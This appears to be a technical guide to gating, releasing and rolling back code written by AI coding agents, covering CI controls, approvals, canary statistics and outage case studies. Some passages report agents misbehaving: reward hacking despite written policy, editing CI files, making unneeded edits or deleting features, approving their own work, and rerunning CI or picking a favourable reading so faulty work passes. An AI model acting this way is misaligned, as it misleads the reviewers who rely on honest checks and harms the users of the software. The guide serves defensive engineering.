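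For the shipping rule, the agent could see separate tests for the 50-dollar limit and for coupons. A held-back test could place a 55-dollar order with a 10-dollar coupon and check that the card charge includes shipping. The manager has already stated this rule, so a correct solution should pass. A held-back test that required something nobody had requested would reject good work, as many of the SWE-bench tests did.

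The team can keep these tests in a separate repository that only CI can read. After a failure, the agent should learn which requirement it missed but not the exact input and expected value, because it may fit the code to that one case. Each failure still reveals a little about the tests, so if an agent needs many attempts, a person should read the change or write new held-back tests.

### Protected files and a fresh run

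Agents often edit the files that control the checks. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) found that agents changed YAML files in 8,031 of 33,596 pull requests, or 24%. Most CI services are configured in YAML, but so are many other programs, so the share that touched CI is lower. Most of these edits were probably legitimate, since a new feature may need a new build step.

A blanket ban would therefore block useful work. A better rule requires separate approval from a named person whenever a pull request changes existing tests, CI instructions, coverage limits, the agent's own settings or the list of approvers. CI should also take its instructions from the main branch, because a pull request that supplies its own rules can pass by weakening them.

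CI can run the old tests on the new code and list those that fail. The approver then sees that one expected fee for a 60-dollar order has changed from 5 dollars to zero, and can compare it with the manager's request. The comparison takes seconds, whereas the same edit is easy to overlook among 300 changed lines.

The checks should run on a clean machine that starts from the submitted commit. In the agent's workspace, the software may work only because of an uncommitted file or a package that the agent installed by hand.

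Running the agent's code in CI is risky because the code can use whatever the CI machine can reach. By default, GitHub doesn't run CI on Copilot's pull requests until a person with write access approves it. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that removes this step, so the agent's test results arrive sooner. GitHub warns that skipping approval may let unreviewed code gain write access to the repository or read its secrets, such as passwords and tokens. A team can avoid most of this tradeoff between faster results and security by running ordinary tests immediately on a machine without secrets and running the rest after review.

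An outside check can also keep an agent from changing code that is already correct. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked three Claude models to review and fix five pull requests that had no faults. Without a separate checker, Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 64% of runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Fable 5.1 did so in 80% and deleted the new feature in the other 20%. When the models received a checker's results, they left the code unchanged in all 75 runs. Five pull requests are a small sample. The checker also covered only violations of particular rules, so an agent that trusted it would leave other faults in place.

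### Required checks and approval by someone else

A check is required if the platform refuses to merge until that check succeeds. A missing result has to block the merge just as a failure does, because otherwise a change could pass by preventing the check from running. Approval should lapse after a new commit, because the reviewer hasn't read that version.

The agent must not be able to approve its own work. GitHub doesn't let Copilot's cloud agent approve or merge a pull request. If a developer asks Copilot for a change, GitHub doesn't count her approval towards the required number, so a colleague has to approve it. Without this rule, a developer could direct an agent, approve the result and appear in the records as an independent reviewer. When an agent submits work under a developer's own name, the platform can't distinguish its actions from hers. If that agent can also use a second account,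 it could approve its own work from there.

Since September 2026, a model can also supply a required approval. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can turn on this option for Copilot's reviewer, which is off by default, and limit it to certain files. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests by bots, including its own cloud agent. Reviewing models miss many faults, so a team that uses these features should still require a person's approval for anything beyond routine changes.

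### Testing the combination that will land

Two changes can each pass every test and still fail together. Suppose one agent adds international shipping, so the fee function now needs to know the customer's country. It updates the checkout, which is the only place that calls the function. Meanwhile, another agent displays the fee on the basket page:

```python
# Pull request 1, in fees.py
def shipping_fee(subtotal, country):
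    if country != "US":
        return 1500
    return 0 if subtotal >= 5000 else 500

# Pull request 2, in basket_page.py
def shipping_line(basket):
    return f"Shipping: {shipping_fee(basket.subtotal)} cents"
```

The basket page works with the old function, but the checkout needs the new one, which requires a country. The changes affect different files, so git merges them without reporting a conflict. The basket page then crashes because it doesn't supply a country.

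A merge queue catches this by testing approved changes in the order in which they will land. GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* describes the process, which here would go as follows:

1. Both pull requests pass their own checks and join the queue.
2. The queue creates a temporary copy of the main version with international shipping added, and CI tests it.
3. The queue creates another copy with both changes, and CI tests that too.
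4. International shipping passes and merges. The combined copy fails, so the queue removes the basket-page change and its author has to repair it.

If international shipping had failed instead, the queue would have removed it and tested the basket page again without it.

Agents make such conflicts more likely because they produce more changes at once. Ten open pull requests form 45 pairs that could conflict, and 100 form 4,950. But a queue can catch only the conflicts that a test exposes, so if no test opens the basket page, the crash will reach the main version.

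### Tests that fail at random

Some tests fail occasionally even though the code is right, perhaps because a network connection was slow. Such failures seem harmless when they are rare, but they add up. If a project has 1,000 tests and each fails wrongly and independently once in 10,000 runs, the probability of at least one false failure in a full run is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 9.5%

A team that tests 200 sound pull requests a day would see about 19 false failures. With 10,000 such tests, 63% of runs on sound pull requests would fail.

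The usual remedy is to retry a failed test automatically. Under the same assumptions, a single retry reduces the false failures to about one in 100,000 runs. But retries also hide faults that occur only sometimes. Suppose the agent's new checkout charges a customer twice when two requests arrive in an unlucky order, and a test detects this in 20% of runs. With two retries, CI rejects the change only if the test fails three times in a row:

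0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

The change now has a 99.2% chance of passing, and customers will still sometimes pay twice.

An agent that can restart CI without limit makes this worse. A faulty change that fails 80% of the time has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten runs. The gate should limit the number of retries and record every result. It should also label a test that fails and then passes differently from an ordinary pass, and someone should find out why the test failed.

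Running the test repeatedly on the old and new versions often shows whether the new code caused the failure. Twenty runs would have about a 99% chance of revealing the double charge. If the test never fails on the old version, the new code is probably the cause. If it fails equally often on both, the team can temporarily stop requiring it to pass, as long as someone is assigned to fix it by a set date.

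GitHub's merge queue has an option that lets a pull request with failed checks merge if a later group of changes that includes it passes. GitHub suggests this option for projects with intermittent test failures. Requiring every pull request to pass is safer for high-risk changes, because the lenient option could let through a bug such as a double charge.

### The deployment gate

After a merge, test results apply only to the exact package tested. Caimito Agile Life's *Your Coding Agent Is Not a Deployment Pipeline* (2026), a practitioner's essay, points out that rebuilding for production can bring in a different version of a dependency. Having an agent edit files directly on the server is worse, since it can create a mix of old and new files that exists nowhere else.

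The team should build the package once, then test and deploy that same package. CI can record the package's digest, a short string computed from its contents that changes if any byte changes. The deployment service then refuses any package with a different digest. The record should link the digest to the commit that the merge queue tested, because that commit has a different identifier from the commit the reviewer read.

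The agent doesn't need credentials for live systems to write code. The deployment service can obtain a token for each release that works only for that task and expires after perhaps 15 minutes. If the token leaks, it can be misused only until it expires, rather than for up to a year with a year-long token. Its permissions must still be narrow, because serious damage can happen before it expires. PocketOS lost its data in nine seconds. Similarly, the cloud version of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, removes secrets from the environment before the agent starts work, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

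Commands that delete or convert live data need approval outside the agent's session. Kiro asks for permission by default, but that was not enough to protect Cost Explorer. To get approval, the agent submits the exact command to a separate service, which shows a second person what the command would affect. If that person approves, the service runs the command with its own credential. Any edit to the command requires a new approval.

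### Why written instructions are not a limit

A team may write "never touch production" in the instruction file that an agent reads at the start of each session. This is worth doing, since Gomez's written policy more than halved reward hacking, but the agents still did it in 9.7% of runs. For Claude Code, Anthropic distinguishes between instructions in the CLAUDE.md file, which affect what the model tries to do, and separate permission rules, which determine what the program allows.

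Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and Anthropic warns that this may remove the message in which a user set a limit.

| Limit | What enforces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to the agent | The model's own compliance | The model misreads or ignores it |
| A second model that reviews actions | That model's judgement | It misjudges the action |
| A rule against certain commands | The agent's program | A different command has the same effect |
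| A sandbox, which restricts the files and networks that a program can reach | The operating system | The team makes it too wide |
| No credential for the live system | The live system | Someone leaves a credential within reach |

Anthropic cautions that a rule against a command isn't a security boundary and recommends a sandbox where the limit has to hold. The safest way to protect the shop's database is to give the agent no working credential for it, because then nobody needs to predict every harmful command.

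### Defaults in two products

GitHub's documentation from June 2026 and Anthropic's from November 2026 describe quite different starting points:

| Action | Copilot cloud agent | Claude Code in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading code | One branch only | Most branches, including the main version |
| Approving its own pull request | Impossible | A second model blocks it |
| Merging | Impossible | A second model blocks it if no human has approved |
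| CI | Waits for a person's approval | A second model blocks attempts to disable checks |

Copilot's limits apply to its GitHub account, but Claude Code commonly runs on a developer's own computer with the developer's access. Recent versions start interactive sessions in a mode where a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, reviews actions that might do harm. By default, the classifier blocks production deployments and mass deletion of cloud storage, but a user can lift many of its blocks by naming the specific action in the chat. Anthropic states that the mode "does not guarantee safety".

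The first row of the table shows the most important difference for a merge gate. If the shop's repository doesn't protect its main version, Claude Code can add code there without a pull request, skipping every check that depends on one. Protection set in the repository still applies to Claude Code, so the team should protect the main version there. Administrators can also add rules to centrally managed settings. Anthropic says these rules block an action before it reaches the classifier.

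### Testing the agent's configuration

A change to an agent's instructions can affect every later pull request, so it needs tests too. In a guide to using Claude Code, Anthropic recommends collecting 20 to 50 real tasks from recent work, each with checks that define an acceptable result. CI runs the agent on these tasks whenever someone changes its instructions or settings, and on a schedule. After an incident in production, the team adds a task that would have revealed the problem.

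In Anthropic's example, an insurer's instructions to its agent forbid recording the full contents of replies to customers. Someone deletes that line to shorten the file, which seems safe because another program already checks for fields marked as personal. When the agent repeats an old task under the new instructions, it records a whole reply, including a customer's name and telephone number in an ordinary text field that nobody has marked as personal. That program finds nothing, but a separate check fails, and the line goes back into the file before the change merges.

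The test system saves a copy of the checks, removes them from the agent's copy of the code, and grades the result with the saved copy. This applies the principle of independent evidence to the agent's own configuration.

The threshold has to allow for variation in agents' results. If an agent independently succeeds at each of 20 tasks 95% of the time, it will pass all 20 in only 36% of runs, so a team that required a perfect score would reject most harmless changes. The team can instead run each task several times under the old and new instructions and compare the success rates, while still treating a single leak of personal data as a failure.

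### When automatic merging is defensible

Automatic merging makes sense for changes in the routine class, such as corrections to documentation or the removal of unused code by a task with a good record. Fixed rules, not the agent, should assign the class. All required checks must run outside the agent's control, and the change must be easy to reverse. If merging also triggers deployment, the change needs enough evidence for release as well.

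Larger features need more than passing tests before they are merged, because automatic merging would let in the kind of patches that METR's maintainers rejected even though the tests had passed.

People should also read a random sample of the automatic merges. If they read 300 and find no faults, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% contain a fault that those readers would notice. That may be good enough for help pages, but not for payments. If the sample reveals a serious fault, the team should suspend automatic merging for that kind of task until it knows why the checks missed the fault. A daily limit like Meta's also keeps a repeated mistake from spreading through hundreds of files overnight.

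## Releasing to a small share of users first

A package can pass every gate and still fail when customers use it, because the test system differs from the live one. The shop's test database may hold a hundred complete accounts, while the live one includes ten-year-old accounts with no postcode. The tests place orders one at a time, but many customers order at once on the morning of a sale. Some customers still run a version of the mobile app that nobody on the team has installed. An agent is likely to miss these conditions if nothing in the repository describes them.

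A limited release exposes only a few customers to such a defect at first. In the earlier payments example, a defect would cost 160,000 dollars, so a 2% chance of one meant an expected loss of 3,200 dollars. If the team finds the defect while only 5% of customers use the new version, and all the harm shrinks in proportion, the expected loss falls to 160 dollars. A limited release doesn't make the defect less likely, and it saves nothing if the team finds the defect only after everyone has the new version.

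### Four ways to limit exposure

| Method | Who depends on the new version | What it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow traffic | Nobody | Crashes, slow replies and different results on real requests | Extra servers, and work to stop the copy from charging cards or sending email |
| Feature flag | Whoever the team selects, such as its own staff | How one feature behaves, separately from the rest of the release | Two paths through the code to test and later tidy up |
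| Canary release | A small random share of customers | More errors, slower pages or fewer orders than with the old version | Some customers meet the faults, and small differences take hours to show |
| Region-by-region release | Everyone in one place | Faults tied to local machines, currencies or traffic | Days of waiting, with different versions in use |

With shadow traffic, the shop sends a copy of each real request to the new version and records the reply, but customers see only the old version's reply. For free shipping, the team can compare the two versions' fees on every real basket. The fees should differ on all baskets of 50 dollars or more and on no others. If the agent wrote `>` instead of `>=`, the first basket of exactly 50 dollars would expose the fault before anyone paid the wrong fee. The new version must not charge anyone's card for a copied request, so the team has to connect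 it to a stand-in for the payment service. The test therefore provides no evidence that real payments work.

A feature flag lets the shop deploy the new code with free shipping switched off, then turn it on for employees first and customers later. In *Google SRE工作手册*, the Chinese edition of Google's handbook on running large services, Beyer, Murphy and colleagues (2020) point out that a team can switch on the features in a release one by one and disable only those that fail. As paddo warns, the flag has to exist before an outage starts, because adding one during the outage requires another deployment. Each flag also doubles the number of possible on-off combinations, so ten flags allow 1,024.

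A flag protects customers only from the code behind it. If the agent reorganised the checkout while adding free shipping, everyone gets the reorganised checkout even when the flag is off. CI should therefore run the old tests with the flag off as well as the new tests with it on.

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the same handbook, defines a canary as a partial, time-limited deployment together with its evaluation. Without the evaluation, it is only a slow release. According to paddo, Amazon starts on one machine, moves to a small region and then to larger ones, waits hours between steps, and takes most of a week to reach everywhere. Vercel releases to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each stage, so everyone has the new version after a day.

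During a slow release, old and new versions have to work together. Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that directs web traffic, failed for eight and a half hours on 29 October 2025 even though it released changes in stages. In paddo's account, valid customer settings passed through two versions of the control system, which no test had covered together, and produced a configuration that triggered a dormant bug.

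Releasing in stages also delays urgent repairs. Jason Henderson, a Microsoft executive, wrote in a memo that one urgent fix took five to six days to reach the company's systems worldwide, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. He now wants urgent security fixes to be safely deployed worldwide within an hour of detecting the problem. A team should agree in advance on shorter stages for such repairs, so that nobody skips the stages in an emergency.

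### How many requests a canary needs

Suppose the old version fails on 0.1% of requests and the agent's new version fails on 0.2%. The team doesn't know these rates and has to infer them from the errors it counts. It sends 10,000 requests to each version and counts 10 errors from the old one and 20 from the new one. That looks bad, but small counts vary a lot by chance. A standard calculation takes this into account:

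z = (new error rate − old error rate) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the error rate of the two groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of requests in each group. z is the size of the observed difference relative to the difference that chance usually produces. If the two versions were equally good, z would fall outside the range from −2 to 2 in only about 5% of canaries.

In this case p is 30 ÷ 20,000, or 0.0015, and z is 0.001 ÷ 0.00055, or about 1.8. Two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about 7% of the time, so the evidence is weak. With ten times as many requests, it becomes very strong:

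| Requests to each version | Errors, old and new | z | Time at 10 requests a second to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 and 20 | 1.8 | 17 minutes |
| 100,000 | 100 and 200 | 5.8 | 2.8 hours |

Chance alone would produce the second result less than once in 100 million canaries.

Many services have too little traffic for this. If the shop receives 10 requests a second and sends 5% of them to the new version, that version will take more than 55 hours to receive 100,000 requests. The team needs fewer requests if it compares the canary with all the traffic still on the old version, because it then knows the old error rate more precisely. It could also use a larger canary for a change that can do little harm.

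Serious faults show up much sooner. Beyer and colleagues give the example of a release in which 20% of requests fail. If a canary running that release receives 5% of traffic, only 1% of all requests fail, and the first 100 canary requests would contain about 20 errors. At 10 canary requests a second, those 100 requests take ten seconds.

In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report that Waze, Google's navigation app, estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users. The estimate implies that canaries would not prevent the other three quarters.

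### When nothing fails

A canary without a single failure doesn't show that the new version never fails. If each request fails independently with probability p, the chance of n requests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The earlier example of reading 300 automatic merges and finding no faults used the same rule, since 3/300 is 1%.

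To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000, the team needs 300,000 requests without a failure, which takes more than eight hours at 10 requests a second. That standard isn't especially strict for payments, since a company that takes a million payments a month could still double-charge ten customers a month. If one request fails during the canary, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the team needs about 470,000 requests to rule out the same rate.

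The trials also have to be independent, and requests from the same customer often aren't. Suppose 2,000 customers made the 300,000 requests, and the fault depends on something in a customer's account. The canary then amounts to 2,000 trials, so the fault could still affect up to 0.15% of customers. The rule also applies only to failures that the monitoring can detect, and a request that returns the wrong shipping fee usually counts as a success.

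### Choosing measures and stopping limits

The team should decide what would stop the release before it starts, for the same reason that it writes acceptance criteria before the agent begins. Someone who wants to finish a release can easily explain away a disappointing number. For the free-shipping rule, the limits could be these:

| Measure | Compared with | Stop the release if |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping fee on each order | The manager's rule | A single customer pays the wrong fee |
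| Failed requests | The old version during the same period | z is above 3 at any planned check |
| Time to load the checkout | The old version during the same period | It is more than a fifth slower for ten minutes |
| Completed orders per 100 visits | The old version during the same period | It is lower, with z below −2, after 48,000 visits to each version |
| Monitoring data | What the team expects to receive | Any of these measures is missing for five minutes |

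A drop in completed orders can reveal faults that technical measures miss. If the agent accidentally hides the payment button on small phones, the error rate may even fall, because fewer customers reach the code that can fail. But detecting a change in business measures takes a lot of traffic. If 3% of visits normally end in an order and the new version reduces this to 2.7%, the team needs about 48,000 visits to each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

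The team should also leave out measures that the change is supposed to affect. Free shipping will reduce income from shipping fees, so an alarm on that income would reject a correct release.

Adding more measures isn't always better, because each one can raise a false alarm. If a team watches 50 independent measures and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a sound release has a 92% chance of causing at least one. Beyer and colleagues recommend releasing in several stages. The first stage is very small and relies on the measures that show problems most clearly, because the team knows little about the new version yet. Larger stages can then use measures that are harder to interpret.

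### Running the old version alongside

Comparing this morning's new version with last night's old one is misleading because customers behave differently at different times. Beyer and colleagues give the example of a team that compares a Monday release with the weekend before. On the shop's site, office workers may browse on Monday morning and buy in the evening, so completed orders per visit would fall in the morning even if the code had not changed. Running the old version alongside the new one exposes both to the same sales, holidays and network problems.

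A before-and-after comparison requires giving everyone the new version, so errors accumulate faster and the team may notice a completely broken release sooner. But the broken release affects all customers until the team removes it, and Beyer and colleagues note that total recovery time may still be long.

The two groups need to be as similar as possible. Newly started servers are often slow until they have stored frequently used data, so the team can start some new servers with the old version and compare those with the canary. It should also assign each customer, rather than each request, to a version. Otherwise the same customer might see free shipping on the basket page and a 5-dollar fee at the checkout.

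Google automates much of the comparison. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a shared service that analyses important measures while a change goes live. Depending on the result, the release process can continue, return to the old version or alert a person. Netflix also uses a statistical comparison instead of having someone watch a dashboard, according to paddo. An automatic rule can still be wrong, but it applies the same limits regardless of when a release happens.

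### Stopping at the first good reading

Suppose an engineer watches a dashboard that shows the latest 1,000 requests to each version, and she plans to approve the release when the new version looks no worse than the old one. With the error rates from the example above, she should expect about one error from the old version and two from the new one. But there is a 39% chance that the new version will show no more errors than the old one in any given reading. If the first reading looks bad and she waits for another, her chance of approving the faulty version rises quickly:

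| Fresh readings she is willing to take | Chance of approving the faulty version |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 5 | 92% |

Five readings take less than nine minutes. If she instead waited for 10,000 requests to each version and applied the same rule once, the chance would be about 4%. With 100,000 requests to each, it would be practically zero.

Stopping at the first bad reading causes the opposite error, rejecting sound versions. If the team tests each version's accumulated results ten times and rejects the version whenever z falls outside the range from −2 to 2, it will reject about 19% of sound versions, compared with about 5% if it tests only once.

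The team can avoid both errors by approving a release only after the planned number of requests, but stopping early if the evidence of harm crosses a stricter limit. With 20 planned checks and a limit of 3 for z, the chance of a false alarm stays at roughly 5% or less. The version with the doubled error rate would typically cross that limit after about 27,000 requests, or 45 minutes. An agent that runs the release needs the same restrictions, because it can take hundreds of readings and report the one that meets the condition.

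### Rare users and slow damage

A random canary often includes nobody who would encounter a rare fault. If four of the shop's customers this week will pay with an old type of gift card, there is an 81% chance that a 5% canary includes none of them. The team can create a test account with such a card, or deliberately include some of these customers in the canary.

Damage to data can take weeks to appear, long after the canary has ended. The canary and the old version also usually share a database. If the canary stores a faulty address that the old version later fails to read, errors appear in both groups and the comparison shows little difference. Checking the records that the canary wrote is more reliable than waiting for them to cause errors.

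Quality can also decline without any request failing. paddo reports that in April 2026, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three changes. One was an instruction to be less wordy, which made the agent's code worse. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks without seeing a decline. After finding the cause, it promised longer trial periods, broader tests and gradual releases. As paddo notes, releasing such a change to 5% of users for six hours will not reveal a problem that emerges only from complaints three weeks later.

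Other faults appear only under unusual load. On Christmas Eve 2011, a Google service that supplies satellite images received 25 times its normal peak traffic because a website let people follow Santa Claus around the world, according to Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*. A canary on an ordinary day couldn't have shown whether a new version could handle that much traffic.

### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

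On 12 November 2026, a change that had already passed a staged release caused a worldwide failure of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, and of services that depend on it. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained*.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) blames a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers, which pass users' connections on to its services. The defect affected only a configuration that Exchange Online used. Together with the press accounts, the report gives this sequence:

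1. In July, Microsoft began to install a fix for an earlier problem on the gateway servers. The fix contained the defect. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* quotes Microsoft as saying that the release took several weeks and that the change then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.
2. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, a network problem in the eastern United States made Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, switch to the gateway that also carried Exchange Online.
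3. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service. The preliminary report attributed this to an unrelated issue, but the final one attributes it to routine work, as Microsoft was installing a newer version of the service.
4. About 15 hours after Teams switched, North American traffic reached its daily peak. Too many tasks on each server competed for the same internal resource, and they used up the server's processor time and memory until it stopped responding.
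5. Microsoft's systems sent the traffic to the remaining servers, which then failed as well. At the worst point, more than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive. When that region ran out of capacity, the traffic moved to others and the outage spread.

The collapse was fast because each server that failed shifted its traffic to the rest. Losing 14% of the servers raises the load on each of the others by about 16%, and losing half doubles it, so a defect that depends on load becomes more likely to occur with every failure. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the damage, but a separate issue that Microsoft didn't initially describe stopped them from working, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*.

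Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, and the final report also rules out AI tools as a cause, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* Microsoft's early statements were not all reliable, since its first public explanation blamed a network capacity upgrade. But it repeated the denial about AI after a full investigation, and none of these accounts offers evidence against it. The outage is therefore not evidence of how often agents cause failures. It is relevant here because an agent's change would go through the same kind of staged release and could hide the same kind of fault.

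The gateway must have handled an enormous number of requests between July and November, but under lighter load than it faced later. By the rule of three, that many requests would indicate an extremely low failure rate only under conditions like those in the trial. Once the load rose, servers also failed because other servers had failed, so the failures were no longer independent.

A longer canary would probably not have helped, since three months of worldwide use hadn't exposed the defect, but a better load test might have caught it. Microsoft's laboratories had mostly tested weaker machines with fewer processor cores, while the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores. A useful test would have used the newest machines, switched off a seventh of them and added the traffic from Teams at the daily peak. According to the final report, this combination was within normal operating limits,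 so it was a reasonable case to test.

There was also some warning, as isolated servers began to fail in some regions during the 15 hours after Teams switched gateways, according to Information Age. By then the July change was too old for Microsoft's normal rollback and feature flags to undo quickly. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* reports that after the outage began, engineers needed about three hours to establish that failing servers, not extra traffic, were causing the overload. An alarm that compared servers with and without recent changes would not have helped, because every gateway server had been running the July fix for months. An alarm on the number of unresponsive servers in each region could have prompted someone to move Teams back before North American traffic peaked.

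## Planning and rehearsing the rollback

An alarm during a canary release is useful only if the team can restore the old version. A rollback can fail because the old code can't read records that the new version has written, or because the only person with the right password is unavailable. Someone who says "we can always roll back" may mean only that the old code still exists, which is nearly always true.

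### What a usable plan contains

Nobody wants to work these things out during an outage, so the team should write the plan before the release. For the free-shipping rule, half a page is enough:

| Item | Plan for free shipping |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The release crosses one of the canary's stopping limits, or two customers report a wrong fee |
| Who may act | The engineer on duty, without asking anyone |
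| Steps | Turn off the free-shipping flag. If the fault remains, send all traffic to the previous package, identified by its digest |
| Time needed | One minute for the flag and eight for the package, as measured in the last rehearsal |
| Data lost | None, because orders placed under the new rule stay in the database |
| Proof of success | A 60-dollar test order pays 5 dollars for shipping, and failed requests stay at their old level for 15 minutes |
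| What cannot be undone | Shipping fees the shop didn't collect, and emails that promised free shipping |

A team that requires two approvals for a release shouldn't require two for an ordinary rollback, since every minute of waiting costs money. But restoring a database overwrites live records, so it belongs in the irreversible class, and the owner of the data should approve it even in an emergency.

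AWS calls a predefined procedure like this a runbook, and *Implement change* lists rollback safety as an example of what to include in one. AWS's cloud migration advice recommends a review within 48 hours of any rollback, even a successful one. If the rollback took 25 minutes instead of the planned eight, the next plan should allow 25.

### Five ways to recover

| Method | When it is right | Main danger |
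|---|---|---|
| Switch off the feature | The fault is in code behind a flag | The rest of the release stays live |
| Redeploy the old package | The fault could be anywhere in the release, and the old version works with current data | The old version fails on records that the new one wrote |
| Revert the code | Nobody has deployed the change yet, or the old package is already back in operation | The revert conflicts with later changes |
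| Restore data | A fault or a command has destroyed or corrupted records | The restore erases good changes made since the backup |
| Repair forward, by releasing a fix | The old version can no longer run, or would do more harm than the new one | A hurried fix skips the usual checks |

Redeploying the previous package is usually faster than reverting the code, because a revert needs a new build and CI run. The team should still revert the code afterwards, or the next release will bring the fault back.

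The fastest form of redeployment keeps the old servers running for a while after the new ones take over. AWS's *Build safe and resilient deployment pipelines for Amazon ECS* describes how a single action can then send traffic back to the old servers without restarting the old version. This requires two sets of servers during the overlap.

It is safer to roll back first and repair afterwards, unless the old version has a serious problem of its own, such as a security hole that the release closed. The old version may have served customers for weeks, while nobody has tested the fix. Coding agents make it more tempting to deploy a fix instead of rolling back, because an agent can write a plausible one in a few minutes. When a fault is as old as the one behind Microsoft's November outage, there may be no recent version worth returning to.

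### When going back made things worse

On 1 August 2012, long before coding agents existed, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars through a faulty deployment. Its staff tried to reverse the deployment and made the problem worse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives this sequence:

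1. Knight's order router, a program that sends customers' orders to stock exchanges, contained an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using it in 2003 but never removed it.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the code that told Power Peg to stop once an order was complete. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
3. In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code replaced Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched it on.
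4. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check, and nobody noticed.
5. On 1 August, customers' orders arrived with the flag set. Seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders without stopping.
6. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Power Peg then started on those servers too.

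In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. How much of the loss came from the failed reversal is unknown, because the SEC's order doesn't separate it from the loss caused by the missed server. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying most of the findings (SEC, 2013).

The old code had been harmless in July only because no order carried the reused flag. By August, orders did carry it, so reinstalling the old code was no longer safe. Suspecting the latest change is usually sensible, but anyone planning a rollback also has to check whether the old version can handle current inputs and data.

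Knight would have done better to disconnect the router, and the SEC criticised it for having no clear guidance on when to do so. A rollback plan for a system that can do damage this quickly needs a way to stop the system completely while people look for the cause. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody had set these up as alerts or acted on them.

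### Renaming a column without losing the way back

Databases cause many of the hardest rollbacks because old and new versions of a program usually share one. Suppose the shop's customer table has a column called `postcode`, and an agent is asked to rename it `postal_code`. One command does this almost instantly:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customers RENAME COLUMN postcode TO postal_code;
```

Every server still running the old version then fails when it queries `postcode`. Redeploying the old version doesn't help, because it runs the same query. CI may well pass, since it typically tests only the new code with a freshly created database.

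The safer method is the expand-contract pattern. freeCodeCamp's *How to Manage Blue-Green Deployments on AWS ECS with Database Migrations* recommends it for databases that two versions share. The team adds the new column beside the old one, moves the programs over gradually and removes the old column last. This takes four versions of the shop's program:

- Version 1 reads and writes `postcode`.
- Version 2 reads `postcode` and writes both columns.
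- Version 3 reads `postal_code` and writes both columns.
- Version 4 reads and writes `postal_code`.

| Step | Versions that can safely run together afterwards | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add an empty `postal_code` column | 1 and 2 | Remove the empty column |
| 2. Deploy version 2, which writes to both | 1 and 2 | Redeploy version 1 |
| 3. Copy the old rows into the new column | 2 and 3 | Redeploy version 1, and repeat the copy on the next attempt |
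| 4. Deploy version 3, which moves readers to the new column | 2 and 3 | Redeploy version 2 |
| 5. Deploy version 4, which stops writing to the old column | 3 and 4 | Redeploy version 3 |
| 6. Remove `postcode` | 4 only | No return to an earlier version |

The copying in step 3 has to wait until every server runs version 2. A server still on version 1 would save a customer's new address only in `postcode`, leaving the old one in the other column. For the same reason, a team rolling back from version 3 to version 1 must first put version 2 on every server.

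Step 5 already limits which versions the team can safely roll back to. Once version 4 has saved an address, `postcode` is out of date, so versions 1 and 2 would send parcels to old addresses unless someone copied the new values back. If the database requires every row to have a `postcode`, the team must lift that requirement before step 5, or version 4 won't be able to add customers.

After step 6, every earlier version fails because it needs the `postcode` column, which no longer exists. The team could repair this by recreating the column and filling it from `postal_code`, but that would recover only what the new column contains. Suppose the agent had made the new column a number, so that the Boston postcode 02108 became 2108. The correct values for old customers are still in `postcode` until step 6, but afterwards they exist only in backups.

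Removing the old column doesn't benefit customers, so the team can wait a month to let rarely used programs run, such as an accountant's month-end report. It can also block access to the column for a few days before removing it. If something breaks, the team can restore access in seconds.

Amazon uses a similar method for changes in how its programs store data or communicate. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes splitting such a change into two deployments. The first lets every server read the new format while all of them still write the old one, and the second makes them write the new format. The team can safely reverse either deployment on its own but not both, because the original version can't read data in the new format. Amazon therefore checks that the first deployment has reached every server, then usually waits a few days before starting the second.

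Even a one-line change can need its rollback planned and rehearsed. In one of AWS's examples, servers signal to each other every five seconds to show that they are working, and a programmer changes the interval to ten by editing one number. During the deployment, servers still running the old code receive no signal for more than five seconds, treat the updated servers as failed and close the connection.

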